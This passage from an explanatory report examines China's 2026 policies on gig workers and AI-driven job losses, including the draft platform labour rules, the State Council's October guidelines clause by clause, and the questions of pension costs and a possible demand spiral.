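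Twelve people can't represent 200 million, but a much larger survey had a similar result. Peking University surveyed 30,000 delivery workers, and fewer than 10% said they would support mandatory contributions. Reuters puts the cost at about 10% of the worker's income for the worker and roughly a quarter for the employer. On an income of 6,000 yuan a month, the worker would pay about 600 yuan and the employer about 1,500. A freelancer with no employer would have to pay all 2,100 yuan for the same cover, though voluntary members usually join only some of the schemes and pay less.

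Workers also have some reason to doubt that their pension contributions will pay off. In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences warned that the national pension fund could run out by 2035, and in 2024 it estimated that later retirement could delay this by eight or nine years. Angel An would be in her early forties by then. Ting Lu, chief China economist at the bank Nomura, thinks the urgent task is to make it easier for flexible workers to join the employee system, so that they worry less and spend more, but simpler enrollment won't help much if the main obstacle is the cost of contributions.

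### Is flexibility a kind of welfare?

Dandan Zhang, a Peking University economist who has measured which Chinese jobs AI could affect, set off a public row in August 2026 with comments on a popular financial show about protection for gig workers. She argued that from the perspective of labour economics, "flexibility itself is a form of ..." because regular employees give up control of their schedules in return for pensions and other benefits, while flexible workers have weaker protection but more control over their time.

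AsiaOne's *China's netizens rage against professor* (2026), another Reuters story, describes a furious reaction. Hu Xijin, a nationalist commentator and former editor of the Global Times, called the remarks shocking and unacceptable and told Zhang to apologise where appropriate. One user of the social network Weibo accused experts like her of rubbing salt into the wounds of people without job security. Another wrote that delivery workers race against the algorithm without rest and do flexible work because they have no alternative. Others defended her, pointing out that she has spent much of her career documenting gig workers' difficulties and arguing for their social security. Zhang did not respond to Reuters.

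Her argument is a standard explanation of why some jobs pay less or offer fewer benefits, and it fits some people. Wang, a 42-year-old in Shenzhen who delivers for the food platform Meituan whenever he likes, told CNA that he earns 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a month and gets no social insurance through his work. Frequent riders on fixed shifts average about 7,000 yuan. Wang knows roughly what he gives up by choosing his own hours, and he prefers to work this way.

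The argument that control over their time makes up for gig workers' lack of a pension works only if they could have had a job with one. Most ride-hailing drivers started because they were unemployed, so they hadn't turned down a pension to get that control. Some gig workers don't get the control either. Yang Yuhao, who rides for a Meituan contractor, had worked for more than 20 days without a day off because the delivery station decides which days he takes off. The argument is even weaker for a translator who has lost her orders to AI. She had the same freedom when she was earning a living, so it can't compensate her for the income she has lost since.

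### What the proposed platform rules would change

In April 2026 the Communist Party's leadership and the State Council promised gig workers standardised labour practices and better conditions by 2027. People's Daily Online's *New policy to strengthen rights for new occupations* reports that the policy also requires platforms to file their algorithms with regulators. On 8 October the labour ministry published a 54-article draft, written with six other departments, that would make much of this binding. The draft covers the roughly 84 million people in "new forms of employment", not everyone in flexible employment.

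The draft divides workers by how much control a company has over them, according to Xinhua's *新就业形态劳动者权益保障新规回应哪些关切* (2026). Workers who meet the legal test for employment must get a labour contract. Those who don't meet it but work under a platform's rules and instructions must get a written agreement and a set of basic rights. The draft does not apply to people who run their own business through a platform or work as freelancers. It therefore does not cover an illustrator who finds clients on an art site or a translator whose clients come to her directly.

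For drivers and riders, the most valuable clause may be the one that would keep their earnings, after they pay for their own equipment, from falling below the local minimum wage. Whether it would raise Bao Zhang's pay depends on whether officials apply a monthly or an hourly minimum, and on which hours they count. He makes 6,000 yuan a month after costs, far above any monthly minimum wage in China. But if all of his roughly 442 hours count, the platform would have to raise that to about 10,600 yuan to meet Beijing's 2019 hourly minimum. If only time with a passenger counts, and that is seven of his 17 hours a day, he makes about 33 yuan an hour and is owed nothing.

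How the rule treats waiting time also determines whether it would protect drivers from robotaxis. If waiting time counts, a driver who gets fewer trips still earns the minimum, and the platform bears the cost. The platform would then have a strong reason to let fewer drivers log in.

Other clauses would require platforms to pay at least once a month, charge no fee for withdrawing earnings and pay more on public holidays. Platforms would also have to set maximum working hours and allow a rest after four hours of continuous work. Chen, a driver in Shenzhen who takes home about 10,000 yuan a month, told CNA that "when we rest, we don't earn". If she works 26 days a month, each extra day off costs her about 385 yuan, and the draft doesn't require anyone to pay her for it.

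The draft rules would require platforms to explain in outline how their software allocates orders and sets pay. Platforms could not hold everyone to a standard based on exceptional results, so one very fast rider's times should no longer become every rider's deadline. A person would have to approve any decision to stop someone's orders or close an account. Workers who object to their pay or rating would get a human reply within 48 hours. City News Service's *China Drafts Rules to Rein in Algorithms That Manage Gig Workers* adds that workers could download their work records for at least two years after leaving. These records would make it easier to prove a fall in orders, but the draft does not entitle workers to a certain number of orders.

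Platforms have often avoided responsibility by hiring through contractors or by having workers register as sole traders. The draft forbids both tactics when the purpose is to escape an employer's duties. Without that ban, a platform could move its riders into the category that the rules don't cover. The draft also makes the platform responsible if a contractor has no valid licence.

Ou Lin, who teaches employment law at Lancaster University, told CNA that the draft mainly makes existing protections more binding, that some of its requirements carry no stated penalty, and that platforms could still shift duties onto contractors. Workers without a labour relationship also wouldn't necessarily get the same social insurance as employees. Public comment closed on 8 November. By early December the ministry did not appear to have published a final text, so none of these clauses is in force yet.

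Some platforms have changed their practices through agreements with the official trade union federation. By 10 November, 18 companies had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers, according to IT之家's *网络货运、网约车、网约配送、快递 4 个行业 18 家重点平台企业完成算法协商* (2026). The ride-hailing companies Didi and T3 wrote the local hourly minimum wage into theirs, and the freight platform Huolala promised to cut its overall commission to about 9%. Meituan and its rival Taobao stopped fining riders for late deliveries. But riders who lose points for lateness can still be suspended or given worse orders, according to City News Service's *Delivery Fines End at Meituan and Taobao, but Points Still Pressure Riders*, and worse orders also reduce their pay.

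Workers have little power to enforce these protections themselves. China bans independent unions, and people who organise outside the official federation can go to prison. Human Rights Watch's *Gig Workers in China Need More Than Promises* (2026) notes that the April policy also tells gig workers to "follow the Party" and that it calls for Party organisations to cover the whole gig economy.

### Who would pay for more?

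Social insurance already depends on large subsidies. Central government transfers to fill gaps in the system have roughly trebled in a decade to about 3 trillion yuan a year, or 10% of total expenditure, according to an analysis by the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics cited by Reuters. The March 2026 government work report promised policies to help flexible workers join the system, according to *New forms of employment set to receive solid govt support* (Cheng, 2026) in China Daily.

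About 130 million of China's 200 million flexible workers are outside the employee pension scheme. If the state contributed the quarter of their income that an employer normally would, the cost would be roughly 1.6 trillion yuan a year, more than half of what the central government now transfers. This rough estimate assumes that they earn an average of 4,000 yuan a month, which is an invented figure.

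Local subsidies are much smaller. In 2026, Sichuan province is refunding 10% of platforms' contributions for couriers and food-delivery riders they register for the first time. A platform that contributes 1,500 yuan a month for a rider would get 150 back and still pay 1,350, which it could avoid by not registering the rider.

Charging gig workers more would defeat the purpose of protecting them. A government adviser told Reuters that taxing them further would be "highly unreasonable" because many are rural migrants, and suggested birth subsidies as a better long-term remedy. Another adviser wanted the state to support formal service businesses so that fewer people need gig work. Making platforms pay would be easier to defend, but Yang Zhan, the Hong Kong anthropologist, says the government needs platforms to keep absorbing people who can't find other jobs.

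Several of the Chinese economists surveyed by Farquharson would instead rely more on value-added tax, which businesses charge on what they sell. Its advantage here is that it brings in money whether or not workers had labour contracts. However, businesses pass much of the tax on in prices, so it takes a larger share of income from a driver who spends everything he earns than from a manager who saves half. Raising the rate would also make it harder to revive weak household spending.

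The economists also discuss a "robot tax" on monopoly profits from AI. It would fall on the companies that gain most, and calculating it wouldn't require counting robots or lost jobs. The usual objection is that it would discourage companies from modernising production. It would also miss much of the gain in freelance work, where thousands of small clients each save a few hundred yuan by using a cheap chatbot, without anyone making a monopoly profit from the lost orders.

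Some of them worry more about timing than about which tax to choose. One warns that social security reform could take ten to twenty years, and that by then lost jobs and falling wages could have weakened spending so much that falling prices had become entrenched. On that timeline, a translator who is 38 now would be 48 to 58 when the new system was ready.

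## Has Beijing changed its approach to AI job losses?

In October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to be careful about how widely and how fast labour-intensive industries adopt AI, though it still wants nearly universal use of AI devices and software by 2030. Policy has moved towards protecting jobs, but mostly for people who have an employer, so a freelance translator whose clients switch to a chatbot gains very little.

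### From adoption targets to an employment plan

In August 2025 the State Council expanded AI Plus, its programme to spread AI through the economy. The new policy opinions, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, encourage almost every industry to adopt AI faster. The Chinese text sets a target of more than 70% use of new smart devices, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and similar products by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It isn't clear whether the percentages refer to people, companies or devices.

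The State Council also asked officials to assess the risks to employment and to steer innovation towards uses that create many jobs, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports. An assessment doesn't oblige anyone to act on its findings, so this was a much weaker instruction than the adoption targets.

The warnings grew stronger in September 2025, when Shan Zhiguang, a researcher at a government think tank, said that failing to prevent widespread layoffs could cause social unrest, according to Bloomberg's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025). Two months later, a spokesperson for the AI company DeepSeek called on AI companies to tell the public which jobs could disappear first, according to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*.

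On 27 January 2026 the labour ministry announced that it would issue a document on AI's effect on jobs (Li, 2026, *New policies seek to boost employment*). The announcement placed no new duties on companies. In a state-media commentary on it, Qiu Chaoyi wrote that AI was nothing to dread and that workers should improve their skills.

| Date | Document | On spreading AI | On job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
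| August 2025 | AI Plus opinions | Targets of over 70% use by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 | Ask officials to assess the risk |
| January 2026 | Labour ministry announcement | No new target | Promises a policy document |
| April 2026 | Employment action plan | Uses AI Plus to modernise factories | Requires job assessments for major projects and policies |
| June 2026 | Five-year employment plan | Continues AI Plus and supports AI start-ups | Makes monitoring and early warning a key task |
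| October 2026 | Guidelines on AI and employment | Continue AI Plus | Urge caution, require some risk assessments and encourage advance notice |

The April plan is easy to confuse with the October guidelines because both have 18 points. A State Council group approved it on 30 April, and it covers trade wars and other shocks as well as AI, according to ECNS's *Action plan unveiled to stabilize employment* (2026). It includes retraining to help workers in traditional industries adapt to AI. In the plan, the spread of AI in factories is also expected to create demand for data labellers and AI trainers.

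The five-year employment plan, published on 17 June, aims at a minimum to avoid large-scale unemployment, according to its Chinese text. Lexis China's *State Council Issues the Plan for Implementing the Employment-first Strategy* lists nine key tasks. One is to improve monitoring, early warning and the response to employment risks, and another is to promote the "sound development" of flexible employment. The government thus counts on gig work to provide jobs, although some of that work is among the most exposed to AI.

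Freelancers who lose most of their orders still count as employed, so freelance incomes could fall a long way without breaching the minimum goal. The urban unemployment rate was 5.2% in September, World Journal reports. The rate for 16- to 24-year-olds not in education was 18%, down 0.9 percentage points from August but up 0.3 points from a year earlier.

The analysts t3n mentioned on 1 August can't have been reacting to the October guidelines. By May, Semafor had relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a vice-premier was "shaken" in 2025 when China's largest employers described what AI might do to their workforces. Semafor also wrote that Beijing had warned companies not to cut jobs because of AI, but mentioned no penalty. By August, there was good evidence that leaders were worried, and courts had ruled against some dismissals, but the government had not yet published instructions to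 limit the use of AI in any industry.

### The October guidelines, clause by clause

The State Council's General Office dated the guidelines 16 October and published them a week later. The business news outlet Yicai printed the full Chinese text, which is document No. 29 of 2026. The General Office addressed it to provincial governments and national ministries, so it will affect companies mainly through what those officials do.

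| Clause | Main content | Does it reach a freelancer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Continue AI Plus and steer data labelling to central and western China | Only if she takes up that work |
| 2 | Make AI cheaper and simpler for small firms and sole traders | Yes, but it also helps her clients manage without her |
| 3 | Fund AI companies and support start-ups | If she starts an AI business |
| 4 | Create new AI occupations and certificates | She might earn a certificate, but it brings no orders |
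| 5 | Find new jobs in industry, farming and services | Indirectly, if service companies hire her |
| 6 | Urge caution in labour-intensive industries and encourage notice to workers | Barely |
| 7 | Assess the job risks of AI projects | It is more likely to help a driver than a translator |
| 8–9 | Expand AI degrees and training | Yes, through training |
| 10–11 | Use AI to improve employment services | If she looks for a job |
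| 12 | Help displaced workers and pay unemployment insurance | Possibly the help, rarely the insurance |
| 13 | Protect pay and rest, and curb misuse of algorithms | Mainly employees and job applicants |
| 14 | Encourage pension membership and expand work-injury cover | Pension at her own expense, injury cover only for platform work |
| 15 | Adapt pay to advances in AI | Mostly if she is an AI specialist |
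| 16–18 | Monitor, study and respond to job risks | Only if officials count lost orders |

Clause 2 could lower a freelance copywriter's income. It encourages simple, inexpensive digital products for small companies, to help them hire. But small companies buy logos, product descriptions and short translations from freelancers. If a shop owner can soon write product pages with a subsidised tool, the copywriter who used to write them loses the order. The same clause gives sole traders equal access to data and algorithms, which might help the copywriter work faster but does nothing to bring her clients.

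### Caution, notice and the buffer period

Clause 6 is the strongest evidence of a change. Under it, officials are to use AI first where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous. In labour-intensive industries, they are to manage the scope, intensity and pace of AI adoption prudently and keep the impact on workers as small as possible. The clause doesn't define a labour-intensive industry, but an Arabic summary of a China Daily report gives manufacturing as an example. Delivery and driving could reasonably count too, because they employ tens of millions of people, but including translation or illustration would be hard to justify.

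The General Office only "encourages" companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period", in which those introducing AI on a large scale would tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. The clause sets no length or pay for this period and no penalty for ignoring it. NDTV Profit's *Layoffs To Labour Rights* states in its opening summary that companies "must" notify affected employees, but later correctly describes notice as encouraged.

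Even a compulsory buffer would probably do little for freelancers, and it could make them the first to lose work. Suppose a company employs three designers and regularly sends orders to two freelancers, and an image generator then cuts the drawing it needs by 40%. If the company must give its employees three months' notice but owes the freelancers none, its cheapest response is to stop the freelance orders at once. Over time, the cost of dismissing employees could lead companies to hire fewer of them and order more from freelancers. Those orders would help freelancers only if people who couldn't get salaried jobs didn't compete for them.

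### Which AI projects need a risk assessment?

Clause 7 is firmer. When officials review an AI project in a field where companies need official permission to enter the market, they must assess the employment risk if the project could cause large job losses. For other projects, they assess the risk as circumstances allow. The clause also requires departments to arrange help for people who have to change jobs, but it doesn't require reviewers to reject or delay a project that would eliminate many jobs.

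Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, opens by saying that companies are asked to assess the effects on jobs themselves. In the Chinese text, however, the assessment is part of the official review. The difference matters because a company that wants a permit has a reason to play down job losses.

Clause 7 probably applies more directly to robotaxis than to other gig-work cases, because robotaxis need permits. How much it would help drivers depends on what the assessment counts. In a hypothetical city, 20,000 ride-hailing drivers make 13 trips a day each, and officials are considering a permit for 1,000 robotaxis that would make 23 each. If every robotaxi passenger would otherwise have used one of those drivers, the drivers would lose nearly 9% of their trips. The driver in the earlier example, who keeps 6,140 yuan a month after car costs,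 would then keep about 5,240, almost 15% less.

Nobody in that city has lost a job, so a reviewer who counts only dismissals would miss that 20,000 people are each earning about 900 yuan a month less.

A client doesn't need a permit to replace an illustrator with an image generator, and a shop owner doesn't need one to cancel a translation, so clause 7 doesn't require an official to assess the freelancer's loss in either case. Freelancers lose income through thousands of small decisions like these, none large enough to count as a project.

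### Benefits, pensions and pay

Under clause 12, displaced workers who qualify are to get career advice, training, job recommendations and help with starting a business. Freelancers aren't excluded, but they may find it hard to show that AI caused their loss when no employer has dismissed them. Officials are also to pay unemployment insurance promptly and in full to people who already qualify for it. The clause doesn't create a benefit for people outside the scheme, who include most freelancers.

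Clause 14 covers flexible workers by name. It encourages them to join the employee pension scheme and promises to expand the trial of work-injury cover for people in new forms of employment. The labour ministry had already announced similar plans in July, according to People's Daily. Even the clause's promise to use the gains from AI to protect jobs and livelihoods repeats the June plan, as quoted by the Hong Kong news service etnet. The clause doesn't specify who should pay or how much.

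Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University wants social security to give affected workers a stable income while industries change, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. That would help a translator far more than a larger pension in thirty years. The economist Cai, in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, recommends changing the household registration system as well as welfare. Clause 14 doesn't mention registration, which ties many public services to a person's official home, a particular problem for migrants who drive or deliver in another city.

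The heading of clause 15 is about adapting the distribution of income to AI, but the clause's main measures on pay concern people who work in AI, highly qualified specialists and skilled workers. The clause also encourages companies to invest more in AI tools that serve the public. Freelancers could use these tools, but they would still have to find buyers for what they made.

### Will the monitoring detect lost orders?

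The October guidelines add detail to the monitoring system in the June plan. Government departments are to share industry and employment data and track which jobs AI creates and replaces, Rai reports. Clause 17 adds a group of research centres and a special survey of AI's effect on employment, according to IT之家. Researchers are also to study AI's effect on income distribution.

Clause 18 requires officials to include AI in the existing system for preventing and responding to large-scale unemployment and to draw up contingency plans. World Journal adds that they should respond jointly to labour disputes connected with AI. The system could bring help quickly if a large factory dismissed thousands of people at once, but it is less likely to respond when 10,000 illustrators each lose half their orders.

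Officials could find out about such losses by asking freelancers how many orders they had and what they earned. They could also use existing figures, such as Hengdian's weekly crew counts, which would have shown the collapse in live-action filming almost at once.

The labour ministry's July plans offer the best prospect of better data on platform workers. The ministry intends to develop statistics on new forms of employment using data from the largest platforms, a survey of workers' pay and records from the injury-insurance trial. These statistics could show whether drivers' pay falls after robotaxis arrive, but they would still leave out freelancers who find their own clients.

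### A turn, or more time to retrain?

Earlier official documents discussed the risks, but Farquharson sees this call for caution as the clearest request yet for slower adoption from such an authoritative body.

The Peking University economist Dandan Zhang also describes the guidelines as an important shift. She told China Daily that the labour market used to adjust after technology had advanced, whereas the government now wants to consider employment from the start, including when companies develop and introduce AI. She thinks there is still time to prepare, because companies take a while to put a new technology into wide use. That may be true of a factory or a bank, but the agencies Pan Ting translates for began cutting her rates in 2024, and film crews lost most of their shoots within weeks of a new video model's release.

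There is also a good case that the basic policy hasn't changed. Under the first clause of the guidelines, officials are to press on with AI Plus, and under clause 8, universities are to expand urgently needed AI courses at an exceptional pace. Farquharson concludes that the government still strongly favours spreading AI and mainly wants more time for retraining. He thinks its recent support for human actors was a response to a glut of AI micro-dramas, much like its handling of overcapacity in other industries, and not a turn against AI. In March, Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI* had already described AI Plus as a dual-track policy that promotes technology while strengthening social protection.

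The cautious wording also predates the AI Plus opinions of August 2025. That July, a commentary credited to Xinhua urged careful control of the "scope, intensity and pace" at which AI replaces labour. It named translators and concept artists among those who feared for their work, and suggested more flexible social insurance contributions for people who had lost work. In the October guidelines, the State Council's General Office made the advice about pace an instruction, but applied it to labour-intensive industries, which probably excludes translators and artists.

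Both interpretations fit the text. The request for caution is a real change, because an official who wants to delay a project can now cite it. But only the adoption target has a percentage and a date. A local official could easily report that AI use had reached 90%, but would find it much harder to show that officials had adopted it at a prudent pace. Unless Beijing also judges local governments by how many jobs or how much income they protect, the adoption target will probably influence them more.

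AI adoption was already well advanced when the guidelines appeared. More than 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan were using AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). The core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan that year, so a general slowdown in adoption would hurt a large and growing business.

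### Why economists fear a spiral of falling demand

The economists Farquharson surveyed disagree about whether AI will eventually create enough jobs, but nearly all expect it to hurt employment and incomes in the near term. Many fear a spiral in which displaced workers spend less, companies lose sales, and those companies then use AI to cut more jobs. Chinese companies are especially likely to make such cuts because weak demand and poor returns on investment have already squeezed their profits.

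Xu Tianchen, an economist at the Economist Intelligence Unit, compares this to the paradox of thrift, in which saving makes sense for each household but hurts everyone if all do it at once. A company that replaces an illustrator saves her whole fee and loses almost no sales, because she spent most of her money elsewhere. If every company does the same, each also loses customers whom the others used to pay.

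A simple model shows when this lowers total spending. Let L be the income that AI takes from workers and gives to companies, w the share of it that workers would have spent, and c the share that companies and their owners spend or invest. The first change in spending is

L × (c − w)

Suppose L is 100 million yuan, workers would have spent 80% of it, and companies spend or invest 40%. Spending first falls by 40 million yuan. If companies respond by cutting costs, so that each yuan of lost sales removes another half yuan of spending, the next falls are 20 million, 10 million and so on. The total fall is 80 million yuan, twice the first.

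If companies spend or invest 90% of the money instead, spending rises. The spiral therefore depends on what companies do with their savings. Chen Bo, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that China lacks investments with a good enough return. If he is right, companies may leave much of the money unspent, which makes the spiral more likely.

The model leaves out lower prices and new products, which could prevent a spiral. Competition might force companies to pass their savings on to customers, who would then have more to spend on other things. Lower prices can also attract enough new buyers to raise total spending, as they did for character drawings on the art site Mihuashi. Xu says the outcome depends on whether AI creates enough new demand. Cars replaced horse-drawn carriages and created demand for long-distance travel, but it isn't yet clear whether AI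 will have a similar effect.

Cai Fang would encourage services where a lower price brings in many more customers and people still do much of the work. That could create jobs for displaced workers even if AI keeps spreading. Wei Qijia, a researcher at the State Information Center, suggests regulating displacement that brings no benefit to society. Such regulation could cover the dismissals at the music streaming platforms whose managers overestimated AI. But managers usually discover such mistakes only after the workers have gone, so officials would find them very hard to identify in advance.

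The fear of a spiral gives the government a reason to slow AI adoption that no single company has, and a reason to focus on industries with many workers. If a million freelancers each lost half their income, the total earnings of the workforce would barely fall, so their losses could be severe without causing the damage to demand that worries the economists.

### What has happened since October?

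National officials have mostly repeated the guidelines. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised closer monitoring of AI's effect on jobs and better social security. Wang also wants to add occupations such as model trainer and data annotator to the national classification. The agency plans to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. It listed subjects for the law including data, computing power, algorithms, safety and ethics, but Lianhe Zaobao's report doesn't mention any duty to protect jobs.

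Xu told the newspaper that official guidance on layoffs could follow. Chen Bo wants the government to do more to slow the replacement of workers, because old jobs disappear faster than new industries emerge. A rule on layoffs would not protect freelancers unless it also covered companies that stop placing orders with them.

Local governments must carry out most of the guidelines, and Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* reports that they are to do so according to local conditions. Provinces therefore have room to protect their workers or to do very little.

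Before October, at least one large city was pushing to spread AI quickly. In December 2025 Chongqing's government set targets of more than 70% AI use by 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and more than 80% by 2027. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), issued on 31 July, sets a target of more than 90% by 2030. If the city heeds the call for caution, it may have to move more slowly towards these targets, at least in industries with many workers.

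By early December local officials had had only six weeks to respond to the guidelines, so it is too soon to judge enforcement. Robotaxi permits could provide an early test. Regulators froze new permits for months after Baidu's breakdown in Wuhan, which shows they can hold back a technology they consider unsafe. If they now publish an estimate of drivers' lost income before approving a new fleet, or limit the fleet's size because of that estimate, the guidelines will have changed regulators' practice as well as the official language.
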